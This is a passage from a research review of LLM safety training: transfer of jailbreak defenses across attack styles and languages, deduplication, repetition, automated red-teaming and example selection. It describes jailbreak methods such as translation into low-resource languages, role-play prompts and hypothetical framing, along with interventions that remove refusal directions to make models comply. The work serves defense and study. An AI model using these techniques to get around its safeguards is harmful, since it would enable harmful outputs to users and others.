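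They then took jailbreaks that had worked and subtracted one style's vector from the model's activity while it wrote its answer. This pushes the model back toward its state when given the plain request, which it usually refuses. Vectors from one style blocked attacks from many others. The average ASR fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector and every model, and to under 5% for most, while a random vector of the same length left it between 57% and 71%. Even the vector for GCG, which comes from meaningless strings, reduced it to zero in all three models where it was used. But the test included only harmful prompts, so a vector that made a model refuse everything would have scored just as well.

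Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different method. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity which attempts would succeed. When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

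The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing, which means that features that predict success for one attack style can predict failure for another.

The two results are compatible if jailbreaks share a component but also depend on features specific to each style. A strong push along the shared component can block many attacks. Predicting whether a particular attack will succeed also requires the features specific to its style, and training a probe on other styles doesn't require it to learn those features. Safety training is likely to have the same problem. Training on examples of a few styles would strengthen the model against the features they share with new styles, but not against the features specific to each new style.

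The choice of models could also matter. The exception in Kirch and colleagues' study was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which probes transferred better to attack methods left out of their training. Many of the attacks in Ball and colleagues' study succeeded more than 80% of the time, which suggests that their models also had only light safety training. Perhaps most attacks exploit the same weakness in lightly trained models, and further training removes that weakness first. If so, transfer between attack styles should become harder to achieve as models become safer, but neither team tested this directly.

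Some weaknesses may have causes other than gaps in the safety examples. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between models rather than between attack styles. Across 20 open models, a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made attacks developed on the imitator work better on the original. Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks partly exploit flaws in how models represent text in general. Training on a broader set of attack examples might stop such jailbreaks without fixing the underlying flaws.

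Some newer defenses try to avoid depending on a list of attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) argues that steering methods fitted to a fixed set of known jailbreaks fail on unseen ones, a claim that fits Kirch and colleagues' result better than Ball and colleagues'. Its method looks for directions in the model's internal activity without using any example attacks, simulates the states that a successful jailbreak would produce, and trains the defense against those states. The method still aims for coverage, but of the model's internal states instead of the prompts that lead to them.

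## Does safety training in one language protect the others?

Coverage is easiest to measure by language, because a training set either contains Swahili examples or it doesn't. The coverage view predicts that a model will be safest in the languages its safety examples use. Tests from 2023 fit that prediction well, but later training studies fit it less well, because refusal learned in one language often carries over to another, at least when the model knows both.

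### The language gap, then and now

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English requests into 12 languages, then translated GPT-4's answers back. GPT-4 complied with 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. In each language with more text available for training, it complied with no more than 15%. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of four low-resource languages (those with little available text).

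Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, so bad translation is unlikely to explain their results. GPT-4's unsafe rate was 1% in English, 4% in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that all four models it tested were less safe in every other language than in English. Yong and colleagues explained the gap by arguing that GPT-4 could understand the language but had not learned to refuse in it. Wei and colleagues had explained Base64 jailbreaks the same way.

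A model's weakness in a language can also protect it. Deng and colleagues put the role-play attack AIM in front of the translated requests. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 81% when AIM was in English but 59% when AIM was translated too. The drop was largest in low-resource languages, probably because ChatGPT understood the attack's instructions less well.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested newer open models on 200 HarmBench requests and on variants of them in 59 other languages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate in percent.

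| Model | English ASR | Average ASR in other languages | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Only Apertus and Olmo still show the 2023 pattern. Olmo looks perfectly safe in English, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. The smaller Olmo 3 7B failed most often in Korean (39%) and Thai (36%) and least often in Welsh (4%) and Armenian (5%). A low attack success rate in a rare language may therefore mean only that the model is too weak in that language to give a harmful answer.

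### Training in the languages being tested

To try to close the gap, Deng and colleagues wrote 50 English examples, 15 of them harmful requests with safe answers, and had ChatGPT translate them into the nine test languages. Fine-tuning ChatGPT on all 500 examples cut its average unsafe rate in those nine languages from 10.2% to 4.0%. When the AIM jailbreak prompt was added to the requests, the rate fell from 81% to 60%, so covering the languages helped proportionally much less against a jailbreak prompt. The experiment had no English-only control, so it doesn't rule out that the 15 English safety examples would have done nearly as well as all 150 in ten languages.

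Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Native speakers wrote harmful prompts, and a language model reworded a sample of them to produce 5,457 safety examples, about 15% of the 35,457 training examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the share of harmful answers by 57%, and SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO) cut it by 55%, with improvements of at least 37% across languages. All six test languages were in the training data, so these results don't show how well safety training transfers to languages left out of it.

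In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) got much worse results in languages with less text. They translated a public safety dataset into five high-resource and five low-resource languages and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on one language or on all ten. The harmful rates in the table are percentages and leave out irrelevant answers.

| SFT data | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
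|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| English | 65.6 | 81.6 |
| Kamba, spoken in Kenya | 74.8 | 81.0 |
| All ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 |

Safety training in English halved the rate of harmful responses in English, from 86% to 43%, but did not lower it in low-resource languages. Training in Kamba didn't help even in Kamba, where the rate went from 74% to 75%. When all ten languages were equally represented in the training data, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages still grew from 3 points to 13. Since the safety data was balanced, Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining.

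Their direct test of that explanation is less convincing. They gave the same ten-language safety training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them didn't shrink. Poor machine translation of the training examples could also explain the Kamba result. Fewer than a third of the answers in low-resource languages were relevant enough to count, which makes those rates imprecise.

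Translating a dataset doesn't add harms specific to a place, such as slurs against a local minority. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic details in translated requests with local groups, events and institutions. With the wording otherwise unchanged, the two versions succeeded about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that broke a model in either version broke it in both. But training on local harms can still transfer. In Aakanksha and colleagues' experiments, training only on harms that require cultural knowledge to recognize reduced universally recognized harms by 78%, more than training on the universal harms themselves did.

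### Languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained models on 44 languages and tested them on 16 others. Their data included about 208,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, as well as harmless prompts and general instructions, and they followed SFT with DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the others. For Apertus 8B, it fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the others.

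Many of the left-out languages had close relatives in the training set, such as Croatian for Bosnian and Spanish for Galician. Apertus had its weakest results in two African languages, Zulu (12.4% to 9.7%) and Hausa (11.1% to 6.9%). Training on a language did not always make a model safer in it. Olmo 3 7B's ASR in Amharic rose from 6% to 23% even though its training set included Amharic. The harmless Amharic examples may have made the model better at answering all Amharic requests, including harmful ones.

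*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares English-only training with training on English and several other languages. For Gemma 2 9B, English-only training cut the average ASR on Deng and colleagues' prompts from 12.3% to 3.9%, and multilingual training cut it to 2.3%. The other languages mattered more for Qwen3 8B, whose ASR was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% after multilingual training. Miao and colleagues don't state the size of either training set, but the translations probably made the multilingual one larger.

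They also trained Gemma while leaving out one language at a time. Across five such languages, including Bengali and Nepali, the average attack success rate in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

### Equal numbers of examples in different languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) come closest to a size-matched comparison in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset with 2,889 training pairs in each of 12 European languages. Each pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer. They used DPO to train versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the internal direction that produces refusals.

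Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model had an average ASR of 59% over the 12 languages. Training on English pairs alone cut the average to 2.5%. The same number of French pairs cut it to 3.5%, Lithuanian pairs to 15.1% and Latvian pairs to 20.8%. Even the least effective language prevented about two-thirds of the failures, mostly in languages that were not part of this training.

English pairs protected Latvian better than Latvian pairs did, with an attack success rate of 6.2% compared with 8.1%. They also worked better than local-language pairs in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian. A simple coverage view has difficulty explaining these results, because it implies that examples in the tested language should help most.

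Part of the explanation may be that the model learned to refuse in English whatever the language of the request. After English-only training, it answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The starting model also matters because Meta had already given it safety training. The new pairs may have restored refusal behavior that worked in many languages instead of teaching it from scratch.

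The results for mixtures of languages depend on model size. The table shows the average ASR in percent. The last column covers only Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Krasnodębska and colleagues class these languages as low-resource, although far more text exists in each of them than in Kamba.

| Training languages | Pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, low-resource |
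|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Training the 8B model on 12 languages, with 12 times as many pairs, brought no improvement over English alone. The paper calls the 12-language mixture the best for both models, but that mixture ranks last of the four in its figures for the 8B model. For the 70B model, language coverage seems to have mattered. Moving from English alone to six high-resource languages multiplied the data by six and cut the ASR in the low-resource languages by 43%. Adding the low-resource languages only doubled the data, but it cut the remaining ASR by 85%. These figures come from a single model per mixture, and the larger sets probably also meant more training steps.

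RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so some of these low ASRs may reflect over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU and found an ASR of almost zero in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which are in the dataset. The safety training may have transferred very well to these languages, or the model may be refusing prompts whether or not they are harmful.

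None of these studies, including the three from 2026, keeps the total number of examples fixed while adding languages, and possibly no published study does. Such a study would be easy to run with the RefusEU data. About 240 pairs from each of the 12 languages, with different requests in each language, would make a set as large as the English one.

### How refusal crosses between languages

Safety training is usually thought to transfer between languages because a model represents harmful content in much the same way whatever the language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested this by computing the internal direction for refusal from prompts in one language and removing it. Removing the direction computed from Japanese prompts made three models much more likely to comply with harmful requests in most other languages, and the Korean and Russian directions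 had similar effects. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, which the paper attributes to the models' limited safety alignment in Yoruba.

Miao and colleagues identified "safety pathways", connections between neurons in neighboring layers that are especially active or influential when a model refuses a harmful request. They then took the pathways that English shares with each other language and reset their activity to its average level on harmless prompts. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the attack success rate on one test from 33% to 92%, while resetting the same number of random pathways hardly changed it. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer before the intervention.

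Their theoretical analysis shows when training should transfer. Suppose a training set contains English examples and examples in another language, weighted by *α*. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds the safe answers, and the gradients **g**ₑ (English) and **g**ₜ (the other language) give the direction in which each loss rises fastest on the shared pathways. For a small update with learning rate *η*:

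change in the other language's loss ≈ −*η* (**g**ₜ · **g**ₑ + *α*‖**g**ₜ‖²)

The first term is the benefit from the English examples, which is large when safety training in the two languages requires similar changes to the same parameters. The second is the benefit from the language's own examples. Miao and colleagues checked the first term indirectly, by comparing the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language. Every language's direction agreed with the English one, but the agreement was generally weaker for languages with less pretraining text, such as Nepali. These languages should therefore depend more on their own examples.

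The second term can never be negative, so the formula implies that examples in a language always help that language. Shen and colleagues' Kamba result suggests a limit to this. The formula describes the loss on the training examples, and a model that barely understands Kamba might learn to reproduce those answers without learning what made the requests dangerous. If so, a model with little pretraining in Kamba gains little from either English or Kamba examples.

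### Toxic text and harmful requests

Some of the best-known evidence for transfer concerns toxicity, meaning insults, threats and other abusive language. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on English data alone made several multilingual models less toxic in other languages. It traced the effect to neurons that respond to toxic text, and promote toxic words, in more than one language. How well a model could match English sentences with their translations in a language predicted how well the training transferred to that language. But the tests covered only high- and mid-resource languages, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't support the others.

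Avoiding toxic words is a different task from recognizing that a politely worded request is dangerous. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested both on the same models. On two toxicity benchmarks, every training mixture cut the failure rate from about 20% to below 5%, with only small differences between mixtures. On harmful requests, the 70B model trained only on English still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 20% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. Toxicity reduction therefore seems to transfer more evenly across languages, although the toxicity failure rate also started lower, which left less room for differences.

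A model can become more toxic even as it complies with fewer harmful requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Apertus 8B on their refusal data, the attack success rate on harmful requests fell from 10.3% to 3.0%, but the model's score on a multilingual toxicity test worsened from 4.7 to 11.7. DPO brought that score back down to 5.8. The finding that English-only training reduces toxicity in other languages is therefore weak evidence that such training would stop translated jailbreaks.

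## What do duplicates and repeated passes add?

Duplicates increase the number of safety examples but not their coverage. If quantity alone made models robust, ten copies of a dataset would work as well as ten times as many different examples. The few experiments that come close to testing this suggest that repetition can make up for too little training, but new examples usually provide a further benefit.

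Suppose a dataset of *N* examples contains *cᵢ* copies of each distinct example *xᵢ*, and ℓ(*xᵢ*) is the model's loss on that example. Training minimizes the average:

average loss = (1/*N*) Σ *cᵢ* ℓ(*xᵢ*)

Copying the whole dataset ten times multiplies *N* and every *cᵢ* by ten. The average stays the same, so the model only gets more training, as it would from ten passes (epochs) through the original set. Copying a single example ten times gives it more weight than the others. A dataset full of near-copies of one scam request therefore trains the model mostly on that scam, however large the dataset is.

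### How deduplication works

Exact deduplication puts every prompt into a standard form, for example by converting it to lowercase and removing extra spaces, and then computes a short fingerprint called a hash. It deletes any prompt whose hash has already occurred. This is fast, but it misses near-duplicates that differ by even one word.

Lexical methods compare wording. Take four requests:

- A: Write a tutorial on how to forge a passport
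- B: Write a tutorial on how to forge a visa
- C: Write a guide on how to forge a visa
- D: Explain the steps for faking travel documents

A simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. A and B share 7 of 9 words, so their similarity is 0.78. MinHash estimates this number quickly for large collections:

1. Split each text into words or short runs of words.
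2. Use a hash function to give every word a pseudo-random number, and keep the smallest number in each text.
3. Repeat this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that each text becomes a list of 100 numbers.
4. Count the positions at which two lists agree.

Every word in the combined vocabulary of two texts is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the texts share the same smallest number only if that word occurs in both. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity, so the lists for A and B should match in about 78 places.

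Comparing every pair of lists would still be slow, since 262,000 prompts make about 34 billion pairs. Developers can divide each list into 20 bands of 5 numbers and compare only texts whose lists match in at least one whole band. Two texts with similarity *J* have a 1 − (1 − *J*⁵)²⁰ chance of being compared, which is 99.9% for A and B but only about 5% for texts with a similarity of 0.3.

Pairwise BLEU, which TRIDENT's filter used, also accounts for word order. For each run length from one to four words, it computes the share of one text's runs that occur in the other. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for short texts. For A and B, the score is (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6)^¼ ≈ 0.86.

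| Pair | Jaccard similarity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| B and C | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| D and any other | 0 | 0 |

B and C also differ by one word, but that word is in the middle of the sentence, where it breaks up more word sequences.

Both measures miss D, which asks for much the same thing in different words. Semantic deduplication compares embeddings instead and deletes a text if its cosine similarity to another exceeds a threshold. These methods became common in pretraining, as Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues showed in 2021 that deduplication reduces memorization and overlap between training and test data without making models worse at predicting text. SemDeDup (2023) reduced the computation needed for semantic deduplication by clustering the embeddings to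 narrow the search for matches.

The number of duplicates depends heavily on the threshold. With a Jaccard threshold of 0.9, all four requests count as distinct. At 0.75, A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. Merging all linked requests leaves two, while going down the list and deleting each request that matches one already kept leaves three. At 0.5, both rules leave two. An embedding method might leave only one.

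Deduplicating safety data carries an extra risk, because one word can decide whether a request is harmful. "How do I kill a Python process?" closely resembles a question about killing a person. A filter that ignores the labels could delete the harmless lookalikes that keep a model from over-refusing.

### How repetitive safety data are

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use mainly for testing. They scored the similarity of every pair of requests and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request met a set threshold. For comparison, they did the same with equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

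At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-identical to another, and at 0.99 more than 11% were almost exact copies. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

The comparison with GSM8K probably exaggerates the problem at lower similarity thresholds. AdvBench requests are single sentences that often begin the same way, while math problems are longer and include more incidental detail. Two requests about different crimes could score as similar because they share a sentence structure. Shared structure is a harder explanation to support for the figures at 0.95 and 0.99.

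Golchin and Wetter left the spread of topics out of their audit because dataset creators generally pay attention to it. A dataset can therefore cover many harm categories and still contain repetitive examples within them. The amount of repetition probably varies a lot between training sets, since only some teams, including Egida's, remove near-duplicates.

### When training and test sets share requests

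Duplicates make a test less informative even if the model has never seen them. If 100 test prompts are copies of 20 distinct requests, and the model treats copies alike, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 14%. With 100 distinct prompts, it would rule out rates above about 3%.

A request that occurs in both the training and test sets causes a more serious problem. Let *o* be the share of test prompts that have a near-copy in the training set:

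measured ASR = *o* × (ASR on copied prompts) + (1 − *o*) × (ASR on new prompts)

Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts it has trained on and 30% of new ones. If 10% of the test prompts also appear in the training data, the measured ASR is 27%. With 50% overlap it is 16%, and with complete overlap it is 2%. If a developer draws more training examples from a pool that contains copies of the test prompts, the overlap rises with the amount of data. The measured ASR then falls in what looks like a dose-response curve, although the model's resistance to new prompts hasn't changed.

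Splitting a repetitive dataset at random still leaves near-duplicates of training requests in the held-out set. If 45% of the requests have a near-identical partner and half of the dataset goes into training, more than a fifth of the held-out requests will have a partner in the training set.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether safety text late in pretraining makes refusals harder to undo. Of 1,000 test prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, 196 overlapped with the safety text, 185 of them word for word. The benefit remained after they removed the overlapping prompts. On the remaining BeaverTails prompts, later training removed 5 percentage points fewer refusals from the model trained on safety text than from one trained on ordinary web text instead.

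### What removing duplicates does

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) removed repetitive examples from a synthetic dataset for guard models, which label prompts and answers as safe or harmful. The dataset covers eight languages used in Southeast Asia. The researchers worried that if harmless prompts in synthetic data tend to be questions and harmful ones commands, a model could learn to recognize the form of a request instead of its danger.

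Their filter uses a bag-of-words classifier, which sees which words a prompt contains but not their order. It weights each word *v* by how strongly it goes with a label *y*:

weight = *p*(*v*, *y*) × log [*p*(*v*, *y*) / (*p*(*v*) *p*(*y*))]

In each round, the filter deletes the 0.2% of examples that the classifier labels correctly with the most confidence, then recalculates the weights. Together, the rounds cut the dataset from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The filter doesn't compare examples with one another, although Tasawong and colleagues call the process deduplication. It could keep two copies of a prompt without telltale words and delete a unique request full of them.

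Guard models trained on the reduced dataset performed about as well as models trained on the full million examples, so the deleted 13% seems to have added little. But the experiment didn't include models trained on a random 870,000 examples, which might have done just as well. The tests also measured how accurately the models labeled text, not how well a chat model resisted jailbreaks.

There seems to be no published experiment that trains models on deduplicated and undeduplicated safety data of equal size and then attacks them. The closest substitute tests cybersecurity knowledge. *Primus* (2025) deduplicated 1.21 billion tokens of cybersecurity web text down to 0.23 billion and, as a control, took 0.23 billion tokens directly from the original text. It trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set for two epochs, and the deduplicated set gave significantly better results on multiple-choice cybersecurity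 questions.

The two sets were the same size, but the deduplicated one had more distinct content. If every text originally had about five copies, the control would contain only about two-thirds of the distinct texts, and even fewer if some texts had more copies than others. The advantage therefore seems to come from covering more distinct content, at least for knowledge. Refusal may be different because a model can apply the same refusal to many requests, whereas it has to learn each fact separately.

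### Repeated passes and new examples

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, provide the best comparison of repetition with new data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a guard model on WildGuardMix, a public dataset, to which they added another model's explanations of why each item was harmful or harmless. Most of their experiments ran for 5 epochs, but one ran for 50 epochs on a fixed random set of 500 examples.

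The table shows F1 scores, which rise when a guard model catches more harmful items or raises fewer false alarms. The first four rows are averages over four random training sets.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Examples seen, counting repeats | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 12,500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.828 |

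The 50-epoch model came within 3% of the model trained on the full dataset, which scored 0.841. Ten times as many epochs raised the score by 0.082 over the first row, and ten times as many examples raised it by 0.094. Most of the improvement between 500 and 5,000 examples could therefore come from extra training instead of new content. The difference of 0.012 between these gains is also smaller than the standard deviation across random sets of 500 examples (0.016 after 5 epochs).

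This supports the suspicion that small training sets sometimes look ineffective because the model has hardly trained on them. That may have happened with Guan and colleagues' sets of 100 and 200 pairs. The score in the first row is below Llama's score of 0.774 before any of this training.

The loss was larger than average, however, for labeling answers from WildGuardMix's own test set, where the 50-epoch model scored 0.716, compared with 0.785 for the model trained on everything. WildGuardMix contains many jailbreaks and role-play prompts, so the missing examples may matter more for disguised requests. But the 50-epoch model did better than the full-data model on JailbreakBench answers (0.880 against 0.850), so the pattern isn't consistent.

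The 500 examples were also a random sample of a varied dataset, and probably covered most of its common harms and attack styles. Repetition is much less effective when the starting set is tiny. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, repeated copies of one prompt per attack style protected far less well than an equally large set of variants. Tasawong and colleagues added paraphrases of their prompts so that their guard models would depend less on particular keywords.

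In pretraining, a few repeats also seem to do little harm. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that training on the same data for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on an equal amount of new data, with diminishing returns after that. They also cite evidence that repeating only a small part of a dataset can hurt performance. This fits the loss formula, in which copying every item has a different effect from copying only a few.

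Lu and colleagues had only 219 million tokens of safety text, so they repeated it 2.3 times to fill the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. Later training on general preferences lowered the resulting model's refusal rate by 24 points, compared with 32 for the model trained on web text. A single pass through the safety text gave most of that benefit. However, the tests used mostly plain requests and measured how well refusal survived further training, so they don't show how repetition affects jailbreak resistance.

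### Near-copies from automated attackers

A model trained to write jailbreaks can supply as many attack prompts as a developer wants, but the prompts may grow more alike. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in alternation, using group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. They found that the attacks tended to lose diversity during training and warned that this could limit the defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Two recent techniques for preventing this loss didn't solve the problem.

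Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker and a smaller Phi-4 defender. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request and got a reward *r* of 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then compared each reward with the group's mean and standard deviation:

advantage = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

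If 2 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets −0.4. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely. A successful attack gets the same advantage whether it is new or nearly a copy of another, so training doesn't push the attacker to find a second method once it has found one that works.

The table gives the range over three training runs, tested on 26 requests against the original defender.

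| Measure | Before training | After 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine distance between attacks on the same request | 0.22–0.24 | 0.14 |
| Near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) | 0–5% | 13–21% |
| Requests for which the first attack succeeded | 0–4% | 58–81% |
| Requests for which any of eight attacks succeeded | 15–23% | 100% |

Each training run produced 36,864 attacks, but these were 384 attempts at each of only 96 requests. Hypothetical framing, such as presenting the request as a story or thought experiment, rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end, although one of the three runs kept a more even mix of attack styles.

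Some of the measured loss of diversity comes from the attacks growing longer, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28–33% instead of 36–40%. The comparison was rough because most of the later attacks were in the longest group. The experiment also didn't test whether a defender trained on these attacks was weaker than one trained on more varied attacks.

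An obvious remedy is to penalize repetition. In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. They reduced the attacker's reward when a new attack resembled earlier successful ones, as measured by self-BLEU and cosine similarity. They then repeated the experiment without the penalty, without training the defender and judge, or without either. The last two columns show the attacker's success rate in percent against two other models, Nemotron Nano 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

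| Defender and judge also trained | Penalty | Diversity score | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Without the penalty or any training of the defender and judge, the attacker repeated fixed templates and its diversity score fell almost to zero. The penalty helped, but training the defender and judge helped far more, probably because the attacker must find a new attack once the defender learns to resist the old one. The diversity score uses the same two similarity measures as the penalty, so some of the penalty's apparent benefit could come from the attacker learning to satisfy those measures.

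Tava's attacker lost diversity even though its defender was also learning, so co-training alone doesn't always keep attacks diverse. Tan and colleagues also gave their attacker examples of nine disguise techniques and rewarded it for attacks that worked on several models. Tava's attacker chose its own strategy and trained against one defender.

The least varied of the four attackers was the most successful against Nemotron and the least successful against Llama. It seems to have found a weakness in Nemotron that Llama didn't share. A developer who trained Nemotron on thousands of those attacks would probably fix that weakness and little else. *Stable-GFlowNet* compared defenders trained on attacks from two different generators, but Tan and colleagues didn't make that comparison for their four attackers.

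## Does choosing examples for coverage beat choosing at random?

A developer who can train on only a few hundred or a few thousand safety examples can choose them to cover as many kinds of request as possible, or pick them at random. A random sample takes no effort to choose and already covers many kinds.

In the earlier example of a pool spread evenly over 500 combinations of harm and attack style, a perfect selection of 100 examples would cover about 9 more combinations than a random selection of the same size. The difference would be about 184 with 500 examples and 68 with 1,000. Selection should therefore help most when the number of examples is close to the number of combinations, and less when the set is much smaller or larger. It helps more when the pool is uneven, because random samples keep drawing the common combinations.

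### Picking prompts that are far apart inside the model

When a model reads a prompt, each layer represents every word-piece as a list of numbers called activations. Prompts that the model processes similarly have similar activations, even if their wording differs.

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, used activations to choose jailbreaks for safety training. Their pool held 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 published attacks. The selection works as follows:

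1. Run every prompt through Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with weak safety training, and record the activations in layer 15 at the last word-piece.
2. Compress each list to 25 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most. These 25 directions keep 73% of the variance.
3. Start with one prompt, then keep adding the prompt that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen.

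If **z***ᵢ* is the compressed list for prompt *i* and *S* is the set chosen so far, then:

next prompt = the *i* with the largest value of min ‖**z***ᵢ* − **z***ⱼ*‖ over all *j* in *S*

Suppose five prompts lie along a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. Starting from 0, the rule picks 10 and then 2. It leaves 1 and 9 for last because each already has a close neighbor in the set. The rule also favors outliers, so it would pick a garbled prompt early because nothing else resembles it.

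When Kang and colleagues plotted the model's activations in two dimensions, the 32 attack families overlapped substantially, and prompts with very different text often lay close together. A dataset with many named attack styles may therefore produce less varied activations than its list of styles suggests. The plot probably exaggerates the overlap, though, because prompts that coincide in two dimensions can be far apart in the others. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on attack methods left out of their training, which also suggests that the families differ in important ways.

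Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same Mistral model on 50 to 100 jailbreaks, each answered with a stock refusal. They added two harmless prompts for every harmful one. The table shows how many of 2,000 test jailbreaks the model explicitly refused. One test set comes from WildJailbreak, and each prompt in the other combines two to five known tactics.

| Jailbreaks in training | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, selected | Combined tactics, random |
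|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Choosing examples for coverage beat choosing at random in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 37 refusals in 2,000. Quantity mattered far more in this range. Going from 50 to 100 random examples raised refusals from 125 to 461 on one test and from 169 to 905 on the other. On WildJailbreak, 70 selected examples did exactly as well as 80 random ones, and 80 selected examples did as well as 90 random ones. Selection therefore had about the same effect as adding ten random examples on WildJailbreak, and about the same effect as adding two on the combined tactics.

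Some of the quantity effect may come from extra training rather than extra content. Refusals on WildJailbreak tripled between 50 and 60 random examples, and the model seems unlikely to have learned that much from ten more prompts.

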